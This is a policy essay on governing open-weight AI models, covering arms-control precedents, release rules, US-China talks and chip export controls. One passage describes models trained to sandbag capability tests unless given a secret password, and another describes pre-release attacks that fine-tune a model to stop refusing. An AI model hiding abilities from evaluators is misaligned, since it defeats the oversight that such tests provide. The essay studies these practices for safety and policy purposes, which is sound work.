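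Inspectors got much better access after President Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the new government amended the declaration in June and destroyed 42 bombs under supervision in August. Inspections had removed most of what Assad's government had declared, but inspectors could get access to the rest only after the government changed.

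Inspectorates also depend on members paying for them. Russia's state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that late contributions had left the OPCW about €20 million short, a quarter of its budget.

### Applying a purpose test to weights

Neither convention mentions software, but both forbid members from helping anyone acquire the banned weapons, so a government that knowingly gave an AI model to a foreign weapons programme would be in breach. An AI treaty based on the same criterion of purpose would go further, banning models made or held for weapons work and leaving all others lawful.

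Tern would be lawful under such a treaty because the Shanghai company trained it for peaceful purposes such as answering questions, writing programs and translating. Even its knowledge of viruses helps doctors. Quantity provides a second check on chemicals, since nobody needs 50 tonnes of sarin for research, but it provides none on model weights. A single copy of Tern is enough for a weapons programme, and a million copies would suggest only that many people use it. The treaty could instead declare that certain abilities have no peaceful justification, but most abilities that help attackers also help defenders.

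Suppose a group then fine-tunes Tern on thousands of worked examples of how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The training examples and the group's messages could prove a hostile purpose, much as they could under Britain's offence for image generators, but the weights alone could not. An inspector who tested the weights would learn what the model can do but not why it was trained, because a vaccine laboratory might have trained a model on nearly the same examples. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group, describes a well-known study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and it generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, some of which resembled known chemical weapons.

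Governments have disagreed for decades about whether particular biological research is meant for defense, because defensive research can look offensive. In 2001, journalists revealed that the United States had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The US government called the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought parts of it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. An army that fine-tuned an AI model for weapons work could also call that work defensive.

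A published training set is an even harder case. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is left with the documents it removed. Suppose a university publishes such a collection to help others build better filters. Even if every document was already public, the collection saves an attacker the work of searching. The attacker could fine-tune a model on it, or include the documents in a prompt to a filtered model. A ban on hostile purposes does not cover a publisher who is careless but means well.

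### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced this problem before AI developers did, and their material resembles model weights more closely than plutonium does. A thief can grow a single drop of bacterial culture into as much as they want, and an inspector who measures stocks may not notice that the drop is missing. Scientists can even make some viruses from information alone. In 2002, an American team announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using mail-order DNA.

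Turning information into a biological weapon still takes laboratory skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Running a downloaded model takes no comparable skill, and the attack code it writes can be used without a laboratory.

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam submitted his results to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin sent his to the British journal *Nature*. That December, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended publishing the papers without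 the details needed to repeat the experiments.

Officials could not devise a workable way to give the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March, after reading revised manuscripts, the American board changed its mind. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

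The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science*. EU rules controlled the export of technology for producing certain pathogens, including H5N1, and the EU's list of these follows the Australia Group's. Fouchier objected that his work was basic research and would soon be public, and threatened to send the manuscript without a licence. He applied under protest in April, the government approved the application within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. His institution took the dispute to a Dutch court, which ruled in 2013 that neither the exemption for basic research nor the one for public information applied. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so it remains unsettled whether he needed the licence.

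The Dutch government treated information as private until publication, and China's draft similarly excludes only technology that is already public. A government that listed model weights could use the same reasoning to require a licence before the first upload.

The case also shows how little one country can do alone. The Netherlands had no authority over Kawaoka's paper, which appeared in May, and many people had read both manuscripts by then. Scientific publishing has a delay because editors and reviewers read a paper before it appears, but model hubs have no such step. Once a model is finished, it is too late to filter the training data, and the developer cannot redact part of the model as one could redact a paragraph of a paper.

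### Resolution 1540 and private groups

Both conventions bind states, but private groups are the most likely to misuse a downloaded model. The Security Council dealt with a similar gap in April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan publicly confessed to selling nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to withhold support from non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw those groups' efforts to get them, and to maintain controls over related materials, including at its borders. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duties bind all members without ratification. Some governments complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature. A committee collects reports on each country's laws but cannot punish countries with weak ones.

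The resolution's "related materials" include technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or make the weapons. A government could argue that model weights on its list qualify. However, the only entry for model weights on the American list exempted published weights, and the US government deleted that entry in November 2026.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540 covers the risk of AI helping non-state actors build such weapons. They think inspections modelled on nuclear verification are no longer enough, because people can run models like DeepSeek's on their own machines. They propose treating the risk like pollution, by taxing developers and users more the greater a model's tested potential to contribute to these weapons. Developers could offset the tax by funding or building tools against proliferation.

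Reading the resolution this way would be fairly easy, since it already requires laws against assisting weapons work by any means. Brazil would need to be able to prosecute a programmer who knowingly prepared Tern for a group of bioterrorists. The resolution would still not cover the attack on the German hospitals, because ransomware is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

The tax has a weaker basis. Pan and Cheng admit that it may be impossible to measure the risks precisely, but a tax has to be set at a specific amount. They also hope the tax will lead developers to add safety features, but users can easily remove most of these from published weights, so it would have to reward filtering or keeping the model closed. Beijing would collect the tax from the Shanghai company, and Chinese policy currently favours open releases.

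### What researchers take from the treaties

A comment on the forum post *Lessons for AI governance from the Biological Weapons* suggests that arms-control regimes take shape at "critical junctures" and are then very hard to change. The two conventions support this. Negotiators of the biological convention accepted a ban without inspections in 1972, and more than fifty years of later efforts have failed to add them. Negotiators of the chemical convention took two decades longer and secured inspections. If governments quickly adopt a ban on weapons models with no means of verification, they may be unable to add one later.

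*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective agreements despite violations, and argues that even partly successful agreements can improve stability and reduce suffering. An essay in Lawfare finds both strengths and limits in the OPCW as a model for governing AI. Partial success is less useful for model weights because a single surviving copy has all of the model's abilities, whereas a government that hides a tenth of its nerve agent has only that tenth left to use.

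Researchers also disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI helps with design but doesn't remove the practical difficulties or the risk of infecting one's own side. It therefore considers what should supplement the existing convention. Its claim that almost nobody has used such weapons overlooks Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The OPCW group is more worried about chemistry, where AI tools and automated laboratories that take orders over the internet could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. If an attacker uses a remote laboratory, monitoring who buys ingredients may reveal only part of the work.

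The Centre for Future Generations' *Double edged tech* expresses doubt that the existing agreements could be used to assess a general-purpose AI system at all. The OPCW group avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on specialised tools that plan how to make a chemical. It recommends keeping a list of suppliers, with special attention to open-source and proprietary tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and discusses testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment. It also proposes a list of warning signs, such as unusual queries and anonymous access to online services. If someone runs a tool privately, investigators can rely only on the physical warning signs on that list, such as buying or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

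## International agreement on which models may be released

A treaty against hostile purposes does not help a government decide whether a general-purpose model is safe to publish. Other proposals therefore focus on the release decision, while one company still controls the weights. A country can impose release rules on its own developers, but its residents can still download models published by developers elsewhere.

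### Six developers and one dangerous ability

Suppose six developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and each will publish its weights with probability 0.2. The probability that all six hold back is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

If two of the six are American and the United States forbids both from publishing, the probability that at least one of the other four publishes is still 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

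The figure of 0.2 is invented, and the calculation assumes that the developers decide independently. If all six relied on the same test results and always reached the same decision, the risk would be only 20%. Real developers probably fall between these extremes, since they read each other's research but answer to different investors and governments. The number of developers also grows as training methods spread, and with twelve independent developers the risk would be 93%.

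The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. They showed that it arises even when everyone involved wants only what is best for the world. If six developers each estimate the net benefit of publishing a model, with some error, the model becomes public when the most optimistic developer thinks the benefit is positive, even if the other five think it is negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true benefit is 0.84 standard deviations below zero, each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it positive. Companies that profit from publishing are likely to be too optimistic, which raises the risk further.

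Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by pooling their evidence or accepting a collective decision. If the six developers voted and published only when at least four were in favour, the risk would fall from 74% to 1.7%. Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite problem. If six governments each had a veto, and each had a 0.2 probability of wrongly using it on a harmless release, they would block 74% of harmless releases.

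### Tiered release

Rival companies could agree to judge releases by the same tests, though they are unlikely to vote on each other's products. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which access to a model depends on the risk found in testing. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, under security rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares volunteers' health data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

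The developer would write a safety case to place a model in a tier. A safety case makes precise claims about the model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. Özcan and colleagues expect formal international standards to take too long, so they want government testing bodies such as AISI to agree on thresholds and methods first.

One argument for common standards is that, without them, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Its main example is that Anthropic warned of a possible weapons risk from Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge and Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models secret anyway. Meta is a stronger example, because it published Llama 4 without a public assessment against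 its own safety framework and was not obliged to provide one.

Every approved researcher who receives the weights could leak them. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of losing or sharing their copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on 4chan. Having researchers work in a sandbox avoids this risk because nobody receives a copy, but it lets the developer decide which experiments to allow.

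### Attacking a model before publishing it

A safety case for open weights has to cover what the model can do after an attacker modifies it. OpenAI tested this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

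The modified model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that any advance was small. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI's attack is a better guide to the risk than tests of the unmodified model. Few criminal groups have the computing power or expertise to match it, but attackers can keep trying for years after the model is published.

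Comparing new models only with those already public would also allow a large increase through small steps. If each new model may score 5% higher than the best published one, ten successive releases can raise the score by 63%, so an agreement would also need a fixed limit. OpenAI set its own standard and judged its own results. Özcan and colleagues point out that the company had delayed the model over safety concerns, but that the process was voluntary and had no external oversight.

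### Delaying a release

Governments could also require developers to wait before publishing a model, which would give defenders time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. But in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own reconstruction of the largest version, so OpenAI no longer controlled the timing.

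If developer *i* finishes a model in month *tᵢ* and waits *dᵢ* months to publish it, the ability becomes public in month

min(*tᵢ* + *dᵢ*),

the earliest date for any developer. Suppose three developers finish in months 0, 2 and 5. If only the fastest waits six months, the ability is public in month 2. If all three wait six months, defenders have until month 6.

A six-month wait would seriously harm developers. CAISI changed its choice of the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks twice between June and September 2026, so a model held back in June would have been outdated by December. The 30-day review that Demis Hassabis has proposed would do less harm. A developer could also sell hosted access during the wait, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for about eleven days, and see what customers try to do with the model.

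### Choosing which models to test

An agreement also has to define which models need testing or a delay. Existing laws and drafts define them by training compute, number of weights or rank, while several proposals use tested abilities.

| Trigger | Result for Tern | How a developer could avoid it | How it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above the EU's threshold, below the one in China's draft | Distil a stronger model or under-report the compute | Better methods produce the same ability with less compute |
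| Number of weights | Below the threshold in China's draft | Train a smaller model on more text | Small models become more capable |
| Rank | Depends on the ranking | Publish before anyone has ranked the model | A top ten always contains ten models, however dangerous or harmless |
| Tested capability | Unknown until someone fine-tunes and tests it | Train the model to fail the tests | New software gets more out of the same weights |

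One advantage of compute and size is that a developer knows them before it finishes training. They also separate broad groups of models fairly well. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten text models most often downloaded from Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. Near a threshold, however, a developer can easily adjust size, because halving the number of weights and doubling the training text takes the same amount of compute. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot would have had to make it 29% smaller to get below two trillion.

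Rank is a poor guide to danger because it depends on how good the competing models are. If ten closed models could break into well-defended networks, a rule requiring review of only the top ten models would not cover an eleventh-ranked open-weight model with the same ability. A developer could also wait until a dangerous model had dropped out of the top ten and then publish it without review. Releasing it would be safe only if defenders had prepared by then.

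Tested capability is the measure most closely tied to actual harm, but a dishonest developer could train a model to perform badly unless the user types a secret password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability. Including hostile fine-tuning in the test would therefore also make cheating harder. The test would still miss improvements in the software around a model, since a program like ARTEX can turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out attacks without changing its weights.

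The most workable rule would use a low compute threshold to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide which models they may publish. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for testing would have to be lower than that. Wrongly including a model would make its developer run an unnecessary test but would not stop the developer from publishing it.

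### The case for openness

Much of what researchers know about how models memorise text, forget it and resist tampering comes from outsiders who had the weights. Cooper and colleagues needed the exact probability of each token to measure how much of a book a model had memorised, and O'Brien and colleagues had to change the weights to test their defences. The seller of a closed model decides which experiments outsiders may run and can retire the model before anyone repeats them. Supporters of openness quoted in Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* also expect it to speed up development and let many people look for security problems.

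Open weights also increase competition. Any cloud company can host the same model, so customers can change hosts if one raises its prices, and a start-up can build a product without asking a potential competitor for access. R Street's *Model Panic* puts the price of GLM-5.2 at roughly a fifth of that of leading American models. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet as well as American military systems. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, because customers rent its machines to run open models.

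A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and analyse patient records without sending them to anyone. An army can use one on a network not connected to the internet. Users can keep a model for as long as they like, even if its developer goes bankrupt or replaces it with a version that suits them less. If a closed provider's servers fail, all its customers lose the service at once.

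The strongest argument for open-weight models in 2026 is that their users don't depend on suppliers who can cut off access. Customers around the world lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Even after Fable 5 returned, a German hospital could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own systems, but it could download GLM-5.3 to do so.

Many governments are already building on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work.

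Open weights can create dependence too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Lawfare compares these models to the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which found it hard to do without. The comparison fits future versions and the hardware and services around a model better than it fits the weights, because a supplier cannot switch off a file that a government already holds.

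Future releases of Chinese open-weight models may be less certain than they seemed. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, possibly including a ban on public release. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, writes in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that October's draft export controls signalled a potential shift in Beijing's support for open-weight models. If the Chinese government stopped new releases, countries that had built on Chinese weights could still use the models they had, but those models would become outdated.

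Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that policies impeding American open-weight developers are the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says it has never advocated banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the evidence on open models is often ambiguous, so people tend to emphasise the benefits or risks in whichever area they already care about.

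These arguments make a strong case against a general ban on capable open models. They are weaker against a rule that holds back only the few models that fail tests for specific dangers, since researchers, hospitals and governments could still use the rest. Hacking is the hardest case for such a rule, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and defenders without access to the best closed models would lose the most from a restriction.

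### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement on releases would need at least the United States and China, whose companies train most of the strongest models. In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the two governments start with a technical working group on open weights. Experts from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from developers, to exchange concerns and good practice. If this went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss limits that no developer should cross.

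Loke and Casper think open weights are a promising place for the United States and China to start cooperating because each country can examine the other's published models without being admitted to a laboratory. Both governments also want open models to succeed and would suffer if a serious incident turned the public against them. Loke and Casper acknowledge the danger that either government could use safety standards against the other's companies. For example, the United States might adopt a test that Chinese models tend to fail, and China would then have little reason to cooperate.

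Open weights may have been on the agenda when the US and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May. Loke and Casper cite American media reports that the planned topics included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, but neither government has confirmed this. After the summit, China announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting planned for September as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

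At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said much would depend on how the text defined an "incident". If the definition covers only attacks and accidents, neither government would have to warn the other before one of its companies published a dangerous model.

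The plans for the next meeting came closer to addressing release. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He did not distinguish between open and closed models.

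Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

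American officials then announced two further results. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. At the summit he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

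None of these accounts of Washington or Shenzhen mentions open weights, although the leaders or their officials may have discussed them privately. On 24 November Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before release. The leaders could next discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

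A working group would fit easily into the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. A binding limit on releases is much less likely. Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models to counter China, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. After Shenzhen, he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

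### Checking tests that took place in private

A published model is easy to inspect, as Loke and Casper say, but other governments can usually inspect it only after publication, when a breach of the agreement can't be undone. They also need a way to find out whether the developer tested the model before releasing it.

Digital fingerprints could help CAISI check that a model and its test report have not been altered. Suppose that 30 days before publishing Tern, the Shanghai company gives the Chinese authorities the finished weights' fingerprint and a sealed test report. The authorities send CAISI that fingerprint and one of the report, neither of which reveals the contents. When Tern appears on the hub, CAISI downloads it and computes the fingerprint again. If it matches, the company did not change the weights in those 30 days. CAISI can then ask for the report and check its fingerprint to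 confirm that nobody rewrote it after publication.

The fingerprints would not show that the report's results were true, so CAISI would have to repeat some of the tests. If one result in ten were false and CAISI repeated 20 tests chosen at random, it would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one false result. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so CAISI would have to run each test several times and allow for small differences.

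Hostile fine-tuning is harder to check in this way. To repeat the company's attack exactly, CAISI would need the company's training examples and methods, which amount to instructions for making Tern more dangerous. The company and the Chinese government would have good reason not to hand them over. CAISI could design its own attack instead, but if that attack made Tern much more dangerous than the company's had, the reason might be CAISI's greater skill rather than a dishonest report by the company.

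Someone with access to the company would have to check its testing before release. China is unlikely to admit American inspectors, but its own regulators already have some of the necessary powers. They can examine training data, algorithms and risks before launch, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the rules granting these powers apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a company that only uploads weights to a foreign hub. The rules also don't give an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during training.

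The United States has a similar gap, because its checks on frontier models have exempted open ones since August. Each government would have to require tests at home before it could credibly assure the other that they had taken place.

A company that skipped the procedure would be easy to catch if it published under its own name, since CAISI would have no matching fingerprint on file. Governments could respond by delaying the company's next release or restricting its hosted services. To avoid this, a company could upload the weights anonymously and claim that someone had stolen them. Comparing weights would not expose the company if it had trained the new model from scratch.

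## Controls and defences after release

Anyone can copy published weights for almost nothing, but running them takes computing power. Khawam claims that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints. That depends on how much computing power a harmful user needs. The possible chokepoints are chips, the companies that rent them out, and the services that run or modify models for customers. Another approach is to accept that a published capability will spread and prepare for it.

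### How many chips a model needs

To run at full speed, a model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Take a model with two trillion weights, the size at which China's draft would require a licence. Users often compress weights to four bits each, or half a byte, so the file takes up

2 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 10¹² bytes, or 1,000 GB.

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model, at 1,000 GB, needs at least 13 chips. In practice this means two servers, because such chips usually come eight to a server.

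The 13 chips have 1,040 GB of memory in total, which leaves 40 GB for the user's text. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid recomputing them. If it has 60 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each, a token uses about 0.25 MB, and 40 GB holds about 160,000 tokens. That is enough for one agent working through a large program, but not for hundreds of customers at once.

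Compression and newer chips both reduce the number of chips needed to run a model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* lists 144 GB of memory for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 288 GB for Nvidia's Rubin.

| Storage per weight | File size | 80 GB chips | 144 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 4,000 GB | 50 | 28 | 14 |
| 1 byte | 2,000 GB | 25 | 14 | 7 |
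| Half a byte | 1,000 GB | 13 | 7 | 4 |

Rounding the weights much more coarsely than this tends to make the model worse. A user with less hardware can choose a smaller model, often one that its developer distilled from a larger one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at half a byte each and fit on a good gaming graphics card. It scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so for now home users have to settle for a much less capable model.

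A user who accepts slow output may not need AI chips to run an open-weight model. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion weights per token, stored at 4 bits each, requires reading 25 GB from memory for each token. An ordinary server with more than a terabyte of standard memory, read at 400 GB a second, could therefore generate up to 16 tokens a second. Export controls on AI chips do not cover such a server.

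Large attacks need more hardware. The intrusion that Korea JoongAng Daily reported used about 1.4 billion tokens of input. Reading a token takes about two operations per active weight, so Tern, with 100 billion active weights, would need 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is about 194 chip-hours, or a day on one eight-chip server. Two hundred such intrusions in 11 days, roughly the scale of the Vapor Panda campaign, would take about 147 chips. The true number could be lower, because agents often resend text that the server has already processed and stored the results for.

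### Controls on chips and rented computing

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip sales during 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The change covers chips such as the Nvidia H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and have an American laboratory test the chips. On 31 May, BIS clarified that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need a licence, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report.

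The rule of 19 November requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight reports a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also requires a licence when companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes rent access to chips with more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or a linked group. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

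National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this threshold into a number of chips. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million TPP. The 13 chips in the example above come to about 206,000 TPP, or 1.7% of the threshold. Even the 147 chips for two hundred intrusions would come to less than a fifth of the threshold.

The control therefore targets companies that train models or serve many customers. It would not have stopped the criminals in Malaysia, who rented a few chips and did not present themselves as a Chinese company. It also covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia without breaching it.

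The rule matters a good deal for large Chinese developers. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when someone else uses rented chips to train a model for a restricted company. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

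Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If the shortage lasts, Chinese open-weight models should lag further behind closed ones, giving defenders more time. But spare capacity tends to lower rental prices for everyone else, including criminals.

### Checking who rents the machines

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would put the same duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department never adopted the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports, although the identity checks rested mainly on an order he had signed in 2021.

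The November 2026 rule indirectly requires some customer checks. A company that sells advanced chips must find out how the foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access with chips it already has. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

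These checks cover who owns the customer, not what the customer does. A gang using a Portuguese shell company would pass unless the operator also checked the people behind the company. Passport and payment checks would make false names harder to use, but they would not have caught the thieves who used access keys stolen from other companies.

Congress could give customer checks a stronger legal basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would cover foreigners' remote access to anything subject to the export regulations, which includes advanced chips but not published weights.

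Criminals could respond to identity checks by renting computing power in a country that doesn't require them. The United States has some influence over foreign data centre operators that want American chips, but much less over those that buy Huawei's. A common standard among the main cloud-computing countries would help, though it would require many honest customers to hand over identity documents, which can leak.

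Monitoring what customers do is more intrusive still. Suppose a million customers each rent at least eight chips, and 100 of them are criminals. A system that catches 99% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,100 customers. Investigators would have to look into the work of roughly a hundred innocent customers for each criminal. Hospitals and companies that chose open weights to keep their data private would have the most reason to object.

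### Hosting and fine-tuning services

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes most export controls and argues that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse. A company that runs Tern for customers can watch for misuse much as the developer of a closed model does. A fine-tuning service can also inspect the training examples, and would probably notice thousands that teach a model to write attack code.

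A company that only rents out bare machines sees much less. It knows how long the chips ran and how much data went in and out, but the data may be encrypted. The fine-tuning in São Paulo took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two chip-hours, so an operator looking for large training runs would not notice it. Checks on managed services therefore work best against people who lack the skill to run a model themselves.

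American law imposes no general duty on these services to screen requests or training data. A host that knowingly helps a customer commit a crime can already be prosecuted, but a careless host faces little legal risk. War on the Rocks overstates this gap when it says that nobody bears responsibility for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models. It calls the situation untenable and wants Congress to extend software liability to the models' distribution.

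BIS might try to regulate hosts under its existing powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the reasoning behind the Fable 5 letter, if it holds, could extend to any company offering an AI-based cloud product. Open-weight models are a harder target than Fable 5 because the published exclusion covers the model the customer is using. BIS would have to base its authority on the chips instead, as it did in November.

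### Using the time for defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to the nonproliferation proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy*. She agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that advanced models could help terrorists cause catastrophic harm and that some terrorists will try, but she rejects their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

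Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, so a government can watch the few companies able to pay for one. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task. She estimates that tasks often go from requiring a world-class computing cluster to running on a laptop's gaming chip in only a couple of years.

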